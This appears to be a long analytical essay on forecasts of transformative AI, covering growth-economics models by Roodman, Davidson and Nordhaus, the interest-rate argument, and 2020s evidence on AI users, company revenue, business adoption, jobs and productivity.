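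The State of AI Report offers the best record of short-range predictions from the same period. It counts 14 of its 25 predictions from 2020 to 2022 as right, 2 as partly right and 9 as wrong. That makes 56% fully right, compared with 54% of Kokotajlo's 35 claims. The report's predictions covered only the year ahead, while his covered more than three years, but most of the report's named an event or a threshold and so left less room for interpretation. His hit rate alone is therefore not extraordinary, but the scenario stands out because so many of its hits concern the central development of those years.

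The two sets of forecasts also went wrong in similar areas. Counting partial hits as half, the State of AI Report's forecasts from 2018 to 2024 were 75% right about the AI industry, 63% about research, 44% about hardware and 38% about geopolitics, though the last figure rests on only four predictions. Kokotajlo, too, did well on what developers would do with their models and badly on chip factories and politics.

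Some people took the scenario seriously before its outcome was known, which weakens the charge of hindsight. Kokotajlo recalls acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that it seemed about right, and OpenAI hired him about a year after he posted it. But if people inside the companies already expected much the same, he was partly reporting an informed view that few outsiders had heard. He does not regard that as a lesser skill, and says good forecasts usually come from watching the right thing before others do and extending it simply.

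Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, avoids selection bias because readers knew to grade his work before the results came in. It predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's own grading.

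## How growth economics was used to forecast transformative AI

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so economists can assess whether such growth is plausible without knowing about chips or language models. Firm evidence that growth would stay at about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI, as she defined it, for the rest of the century. Her colleagues David Roodman and Tom Davidson examined the question using economic history and growth theory. The economist William Nordhaus looked in American statistics for early signs that growth was accelerating. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked at what bond investors seemed to expect.

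### Roodman's growth equation

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a series for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, the series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are very rough, but the economy has clearly tended to grow faster as it has become larger. Its early doublings took millennia, and its latest took 19 years.

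The technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from an equation that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues applied to population in 1960:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s × y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

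Each doubling then takes about a third less time than the one before. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next takes 13, the one after that 9, and then 6. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 years. The exact solution shows the same thing:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The quantity in brackets falls steadily to zero, and zero raised to a negative power is infinite. It reaches zero after 1 ÷ (B × g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate.

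History is less regular than this, so Roodman added a term for depreciation and a random shock at every instant, which lets a plague or a lucky invention affect all later growth. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not taken off by 5000 CE. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in the fitted model, starting from 2019, the chance of avoiding it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for reaching infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

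The predicted date is fairly stable when the data change. Including estimates back to a million BCE gives 2060 or 2041, depending on whether the postwar figures are yearly or one per decade. Raising or lowering the ancient figures within their margins of error gives dates from 2043 to 2050.

### Why 2047 is not a prediction

Roodman regards infinite output as a sign that the model no longer applies. Real inventions take time to spread, which is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. Growth also uses up natural resources. When he added these to a version of the model with several inputs, accelerating growth exhausted them and output collapsed to almost nothing. He doesn't treat that simulation as a forecast either, because it assumes that people never change their behaviour in response. He concludes that an economy whose growth depends on its size is unstable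 and could shoot up or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

The model also fits the last two centuries poorly, and it underestimates growth during the industrial revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its projections. In the same test for 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model projected, leaving output unusually low in the projected range.

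Accounting for recent slow growth makes the forecast date much later. For output to become infinite 28 years after 2019, the formula requires growth of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019, but actual growth was around 3%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) makes the same objection and finds that starting from the recent growth rate of about 3.5% delays very rapid growth by about 40 years.

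### How AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson asked whether "explosive growth", meaning growth of more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. Part of his answer explains why growth stopped accelerating. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike other inputs. Doubling the world's workers, factories and skills should double output. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, and there is more to reinvest. In Roodman's worked example, output rises from 1 to 4 in one generation and to 36 in the next.

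For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke in richer countries from about 1880, because families had fewer children as they became wealthier. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If machines can do everything workers do, a company can turn output into more labour by building more machines.

A simplified version of Roodman's model with several inputs makes the argument exact. Output Y depends on technology A, capital K, labour L and a fixed amount of land W:

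Y = A × K^α × L^β × W^(1−α−β)

Part of output goes into capital and labour, and part into research, which improves technology at the rate

dA/dt = s × A^φ × Y

A negative φ means each advance makes the next one harder to find. Davidson sets φ to −3 based on data on American research collected by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

Suppose output is 1% higher. If capital and labour both grow in proportion to output, they end up 1% higher as well, which adds α + β per cent to output. Technology ends up 1 ÷ (1 − φ) per cent higher, or 0.25%, which adds another 0.25% to output. If the total is more than 1%, each round of reinvestment has a larger effect than the last and growth accelerates. The condition is

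α + β + 1/(1 − φ) > 1

When labour no longer depends on output, β drops out. The table uses 0.4 for capital's exponent and 0.5 for labour's.

| Period | Inputs that grow with output | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Technology, capital, people | 1.15 | Accelerates |
| Since then | Technology, capital | 0.65 | Does not accelerate |
| If AI replaces labour | Technology, capital, AI systems | 1.15 | Accelerates |

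The argument therefore holds even if ideas become much harder to find. With these exponents, the acceleration in the first and last rows would stop only if φ were below −9. The argument also explains why Roodman's curve overestimates recent growth, since the curve implicitly assumes that higher output still leads to more people. For the same reason, the curve cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive.

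AI may not have to replace workers fully for growth to accelerate. In a related model, Davidson finds that it would be enough for capital's share of production, about 40% in recent data, to rise above 75% in both ordinary production and research.

### His probability of 30% growth

Davidson put the chance of world output growing by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100 at about 30%. Most of it comes from a short multiplication:

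1. He gave 45% to AI by 2080 that could do any job a top worker can do remotely.
2. Given such AI, he gave 80% to a strong tendency towards explosive growth.
3. He gave 75% to no unexpected bottleneck preventing it.

The product is 27%, and he added a little for explosive growth from other causes. He warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, and in the main text he claims only that the probability is above 10%.

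Davidson took only the second and third numbers from economics. For the first, he gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's compute model and divided the rest between surveys of AI researchers and an earlier report of his own. Citing his 30% as independent support for her forecast therefore partly counts her model twice. The economics does support the conditional claim that if AI can replace workers, very fast growth is reasonable to expect.

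He thought slower growth was more likely overall. Without such AI, slower population growth means fewer new researchers, and he put the probability of growth falling below 1.5% a year at about 40%. In the most thorough survey of economists he could find, the average forecast was that output per person would grow 2.1% a year over the century, and every respondent put at least a 90% probability on average growth below 5%. The survey had no questions about AI or extreme outcomes.

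### Bottlenecks

Automation has been going on for over a century without raising growth. The usual explanation is that the tasks people still do limit output. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works. Agriculture followed this pattern, becoming so productive that it is now a small part of rich economies, and further improvements hardly affect total growth.

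Philippe Aghion and colleagues built a growth model around this idea. A simple formula of the same kind is

output = 1 ÷ (a/x + (1 − a)/z)

where x is performance on automated tasks, z is performance on tasks that still need people, and a is the weight of the automated tasks. However large x becomes, output can't exceed z ÷ (1 − a). Automating half the economy can at most double output, and automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold.

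Davidson accepts that a few such tasks could prevent explosive growth, but argues that AI might eventually do every task, or that firms might reorganise work to avoid the ones it can't do. He adds that even if people always want human carers or priests, a group without that preference could grow much faster than everyone else. Even a permanent bottleneck might take effect late. In the formula, a limit of a tenfold rise still allows several years of 30% growth before the limit is close.

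Aghion and colleagues also describe an economy in which machines do all the research while people still make the goods. If ideas become harder to find, growth slows even though research is fully automated. Davidson answers that automated researchers would also work on automating production. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't indicate how long automating production would take.

Other obstacles lie outside these models, including regulation, slow physical experiments and the supply of raw materials. Davidson replies that the incentive to remove them would be huge, that a single willing country might be enough, and that large economies have already grown by 10% a year. The last point is weak, because those countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. He admits he spent very little time on this question, although the 25% he gave to unexpected bottlenecks depends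 on it.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; revised journal version 2021), Nordhaus asked whether an acceleration in growth driven by computing was already visible. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which growth rises sharply. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. If it is below 1, workers remain essential and limit output, however good the machines are. If it is above 1, machines' share of income grows as they get cheaper, and eventually output can grow through machines alone. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth accelerates in this simulation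 even though the rate of innovation is constant.

The change is slow at first. With an elasticity of 1.25, each 1% rise in effective capital raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by 0.2%. Improvement of 10% a year therefore raises the ratio by about 2% a year, and taking capital's share from a third to a half requires 35 years. Buying more machines shortens this. An economy could be on such a path for decades before total growth looked unusual, so Nordhaus tested other quantities that should change earlier. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six tests:

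| Expected as a singularity approaches | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising slowly | Passed, pointing to about 2100 |
| The price of capital goods falls ever faster | No general acceleration | Failed |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | It did not | Failed |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Rising slowly | Passed, pointing to about 2100 |
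| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |

Of the seven tests in the published version, Davidson counted five against an approaching singularity and two that pointed to one around 2100. He took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not later in the century. The data ended in 2014 and covered information technology as a whole, so a small, fast-growing field such as machine learning could hardly have affected them.

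Another decade of data has hardly changed the result of the capital share test. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour received about 63% of business output in 2000 and just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Capital's share rose from about 37% to 46% over that period, and at that pace it would reach Davidson's threshold of 75% shortly after 2100. Much of the rise came before 2012, too early for modern AI to be the cause. Productivity growth has picked up since 2023 but is still within its postwar range.

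### The interest-rate argument

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. Both groups would save less or borrow more, so rates should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. A standard formula puts the two effects together:

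r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

At the end of 2022, 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded about 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years. If investors were wrong, anyone who recognised the mistake could profit by betting that interest rates would rise. Chow and colleagues used bond yields rather than share prices because AI could raise companies' future profits while higher interest rates made those profits worth less today.

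"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" supports its theory with evidence that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. As evidence that people save less when they think they may die soon, it cites surveys in which Americans who feared nuclear war saved less, and a study from Malawi in which people saved more once HIV treatment became available.

The argument is much stronger against confident forecasts than against moderate ones. Suppose investors give a probability p that a bond's final payment will be worthless to them because they will be either very rich or dead. They will then pay only 1 − p times as much for it. For a single payment due in 30 years, this adds −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30 to the yearly yield:

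| Probability within 30 years | Most it can add to the yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 60% | 3.05 |

Cotra's 2022 revision put the probability of transformative AI by 2050 at 60%. If investors had shared that view, real rates would probably have been well above 1.6%. If they had put the probability at only 10%, the effect on rates would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

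Critics also doubted that the market would correct such a mistake. A trader who bets on higher rates might wait many years to be paid, and would have little time to enjoy the profit if AI proved fatal. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. The link between growth and rates is also not obvious over the very long run, since Paul Schmelzing's reconstruction shows real rates declining since the fourteenth century while growth rose enormously.

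The 30-year real yield rose to about 2.5% by the autumn of 2023 and was near that level again in late 2025. If AI explained the entire increase of 0.9 points, the implied probability of transformative AI would be about 24%. But central banks were also fighting inflation and governments were borrowing heavily, so the increase may have had nothing to do with AI. In a more direct test, however, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If expectations of extreme growth or catastrophe raise yields, as the theory holds, this suggests that investors had come to think those outcomes less likely.

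### What the methods implied for the 2020s

Roodman's model is the only one of the four that gives output year by year. If growth had followed the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, world output would have been 1.69 times as large in 2026 as in 2019 ((28/21)^(1/0.55)).

| Method | Implication for the 2020s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's fitted curve | Output 69% higher in 2026 than in 2019 | A little over 20% higher |
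| Davidson's growth theory | No explosive growth before about 2040 | None so far |
| Nordhaus's tests | No sharp acceleration before about 2100 | None so far |
| Interest rates in early 2023 | Investors expected no transformation within 30 years | Too early to check |

The pandemic explains some of the first gap, and Roodman's model allows for such shocks, but for decades before it, growth had been slower than the model implied. Davidson and Nordhaus have been right about the 2020s so far, but so has anyone who assumed growth would stay near 3%. Davidson's central claim remains untested because no AI system can yet replace workers in general. The interest-rate argument is based on what investors believed, and those investors did not foresee how much companies would soon spend on AI.

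The date of one older forecast from this tradition has passed. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted their equation to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. It was about 8.3 billion that day. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the forecast, and has since fallen by half.

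## Economic uptake: what was expected and what has happened

AI can spread a long way through an economy before growth speeds up. People start using it, some of them pay for it, and firms build it into their work before output per worker can rise much. Most forecasts underestimated users and revenue, but forecasts of little effect on growth by 2026 have been right so far.

*What 2026 looks like* predicted that in 2026 startups would multiply, the stock market would go wild and some workers would lose their jobs to automation, but the world economy would not grow faster. By 2022, Cotra was surprised by how little commercial use AI models had found. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she considered that the models might be less impressive than they had seemed, or that turning a capable model into economic value might be harder than she had believed. The first explanation has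 looked much weaker since ChatGPT, but economists still argue about the second.

### Users

OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land, but many people presumably use both, so the totals can't be added.

Kokotajlo's 2021 figure of hundreds of millions was therefore several times too low, but the evidence did not yet support the billions he claimed to Collier early in 2026. OpenAI, which had by far the most popular chatbot, was then reporting a little over 900 million weekly users.

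An outsider writing in 2021 expected too few users, but OpenAI, which had the best data, expected faster growth than it got. According to The Information, ChatGPT was still approaching a billion weekly users in late July 2026, seven months after the company's target date for reaching that number. CTV News mentions stronger competition as an obstacle.

Only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users paid for a subscription in early 2026. GDP mostly measures what people buy, so a free answer that saves someone an hour at home adds almost nothing to it. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT's effect on GDP.

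### Revenue

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company earns $1 billion in December, its run rate is $12 billion, even if it earned much less during the year.

In December 2024 Cotra forecast that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be about $17 billion a year later, but it was about $30.5 billion. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" the question, though part of the error may come from the starting figure. The survey's organisers had told participants that the run rate was about $4.5 billion at the end of 2024, and she multiplied this by 3.8. A friend who looked into it put the true figure nearer $6.4 billion. The same multiple would have given $24 billion, about a fifth below the outcome. Revenue grew 6.8-fold in 2025 from the lower baseline, or 4.8-fold from the higher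 one.

For December 2026 she gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives OpenAI's run rate as $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic reported $81 billion as of 31 October. Together these make $131 billion before adding xAI, so her median will probably be somewhat too low, but the outcome should fall well inside her range.

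That sum mixes two accounting methods. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's run rate would have been about $70 billion in September, which would raise the combined figure to roughly $150 billion. Either way, Cotra's forecast for 2026 was much more accurate than her forecast for 2025.

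OpenAI and Anthropic have grown exceptionally fast for companies of their size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that their combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper adds that if the run rate kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years, but says this is not a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow well before then, or AI will remake the economy.

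AI companies' revenue growth may have started to slow. OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat in October and November and 20% below what the company had hoped for, which insiders attribute to customers not spending more. Anthropic's run rate rose by about a quarter in the three months to October, a pace that would still multiply it by 2.4 in a year, but the company warned in its filing that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). Two flat months at OpenAI are not enough to establish a wider slowdown, especially since Anthropic, its main rival, may be taking its customers.

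High revenue also doesn't mean that selling AI is profitable. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That equals about eleven years of revenue at the October rate, so the company is counting on customers to buy far more AI than they do now.

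### Use by firms and effects on profit

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. The two surveys are compatible because large firms, which employ many people, are more likely to use AI, and because employees often use chatbots on their own initiative.

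Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* reports that the electric motor and the personal computer showed up in national productivity data only once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them, more than a decade after their invention. If AI follows the same pattern, use by a quarter of businesses would be too little to show in the data. This is only a rough guide, because it rests on very few technologies and a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI for half its work or only to draft an occasional letter.

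AI's effects on profit have spread more slowly than its use. In 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to corporate profits across 63 kinds of use (The National, 2023). It gave no date for reaching that amount, so the estimate has not been refuted. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than a year earlier, although models had become much better. Some companies that already had a small effect may now have a large one, which this question would not show.

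### Jobs

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

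The report lists AI as a possible cause, but AI can hardly explain how the fall began, because in April 2023 GPT-4 had been out for only a month and few firms were making serious use of language models. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI is a more plausible reason why hiring has not recovered since. The best test would be to compare occupations whose work AI can largely do with similar ones whose work it can't, in the same industries and under the same interest rates.

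### Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu on output

The two best-known estimates of AI's effect on output differ greatly. In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That would more than double the growth rate, which was 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*.

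The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller figure in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He used a standard result in economics, Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Total factor productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital. His calculation has four steps:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, according to earlier research on what different jobs involve.
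2. A study of computer vision had found that only 23% of the tasks a machine could do would be worth automating within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In experiments on writing and customer service, AI reduced labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. The gain over ten years is therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

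Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected GDP to increase by 1.1–1.6% over the decade, including the effect of firms investing more in response, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The two estimates nearly agree about what AI could do. Goldman Sachs assumed that it could eventually automate around 25% of work in advanced economies, close to Acemoglu's 20%. They disagree mainly about how much of this firms will find worthwhile and how much they will save. Changing his inputs one after another shows how sensitive the result is:

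| Inputs | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
| All of the 20% is worth automating | 2.9% |
| The same, with labour savings of 50% | 5.3% |
| The same, with 40% of work affected | 10.6% |

The last row is close to Goldman Sachs' estimate, which amounts to 16% over ten years, once extra investment by firms is added.

The 23% figure is the most outdated. It is based on a technology that companies mostly had to adapt for each use, at considerable expense, whereas they can pay for a general language model by the word, at prices that have fallen steeply every year. The 27% figure also looks low for programming, because the experiments tested early chatbots and not agents that work alone for hours, though it may still be reasonable for much other office work. The 20% figure reflects what researchers in 2023 thought language models could help with, and the models can now do much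 more.

Critics object to the formula as well as the inputs, because it covers only savings on tasks that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the formula leaves out the most important effects, such as AI's use in research. If deep learning did no more than let more fields make advances by spending on computation, productivity growth might double. This objection has become stronger now that AI systems produce new mathematics and do a growing share of AI research, though neither has yet measurably affected national productivity.

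Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5 points a year applied only after widespread adoption, a condition that summaries often omit. For the near term, its economists expected AI to add no more than 0.1 points to US growth before 2027, and 0.4 points by 2034. They lowered the long-run figure in their growth forecasts partly because those forecasts already assumed some new technology, so adding all of AI's effect would have involved double counting. Acemoglu's estimate works out at 0.1–0.2 points a year. Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu therefore expected about the same effect for the years so far, and the data to 2026 can't show which of them is right.

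### Productivity and GDP so far

Output per hour in American business rose 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. That is faster than the 1.3% a year of the decade before ChatGPT and about equal to the average since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the third quarter alone at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly figures swing widely. US GDP grew by 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025, against a long-run average of about 3%.

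AI may account for part of the better productivity figures. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each produce 10% more because of it (the 10% is an invented figure). Output per worker would then be 1.6% higher, which would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth if the gain built up over four years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons, so an effect of this size would be hard to identify in national data.

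Investment in AI is much easier to see than its use. GDP includes a data centre while it is being built, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up about 4% of GDP. The 92% figure overstates AI's contribution because it includes ordinary software and computers, much of the equipment was imported and so added little to US output, and some of the money would have been spent elsewhere without the boom.

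Forecasters underestimated this investment. Goldman Sachs predicted in *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* that it would approach $200 billion worldwide by 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment that year, much of it for AI. Investment boomed but use lagged, and Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist, said in *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that productivity would not rise much until firms used AI in their regular work. Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If companies build as many data centres next year as this year, construction will add nothing to next year's growth rate.

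In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee gave a 90% chance that US growth would stay below 3.5% in 2026, reasoning that if *AI 2027* was close to right, signs of very fast growth should appear by the end of the year. The first official estimate for the full year is due in early 2027. Growth below 3.5% would be weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario has GDP "ballooning" only in late 2027 and its authors have since moved some of its dates.

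### Why the effects on output are slow

One explanation is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises productivity. They must train people, change procedures and connect old computer systems to new ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Measured productivity falls from 100 to 95, because official statistics don't count the redesign as output even though it is an investment. If the new methods later let all 100 people produce 10% more than they did originally, measured productivity rises to 110.

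Reorganisation could take a long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives an even chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years. A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, but a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and train the staff. He thinks regulation is the main reason the gap might be much longer.

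A different view is that the systems still aren't good enough. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data officer, told Axios that an agent's overall solution is accurate only if every step is. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time, so a small improvement in per-step reliability can make a useless agent useful.

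The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) came to a similar view after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build tools for his show. He found that language models could not reliably tidy transcripts or choose clips the way a person would, and concluded that stodginess was not why large companies had been slow to adopt them. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so they may no longer fail at these tasks.

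AI may also speed up only part of each job. If programming takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, 100 hours of work takes 73, and the engineer gets 37% more done. Even infinitely fast programming would raise the gain only to 43%. Meetings, testing and deciding what to build then limit output, much as the remaining human tasks limit growth in economists' models of automation.

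Some observers doubt that uptake has been delayed. One speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* argues that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. This fairly describes users and revenue, but not profits or productivity.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If unreliable systems are the main obstacle, firms should gain soon after a better model comes out, even if they have changed nothing else. The gains should also be largest where mistakes are easy to detect. Programming fits both predictions well. You and Bye suggest that revenue surged in 2026 because coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Customers could check the agents' programs by running tests, so they could trust the agents with more work as soon as the agents improved.

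If reorganisation is the obstacle, firms that adopted AI early should at first do worse than recent adopters using the same model, then do better. Their gains should also keep growing even if models stop improving. McKinsey's flat 37% is weak evidence for this explanation, since better models alone did not increase the share of companies seeing an effect on profits, but bottlenecks inside jobs would explain it equally well. Researchers would have to measure whole projects to detect those bottlenecks. Time spent on automated steps would fall, but work would pile up at the remaining human steps and the number of finished projects would hardly change.

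All three explanations predict small effects now, so national statistics can't distinguish between them. The most useful data would follow the same firms for several years and record which model they use, how they have changed their work and how much they finish.

Scoring some existing forecasts will help to show how large AI's economic effects become. In 2022, XPT participants forecast two figures for 2024, 2030 and 2050: the share of US GDP from software and information services, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 in rich countries who are in the labour force. The 2030 forecasts will be the first to cover a period in which AI could plausibly have changed either figure much. The labour-force figure may miss the early stages of job loss, because unemployed people who are looking for work still count as part of the labour force.
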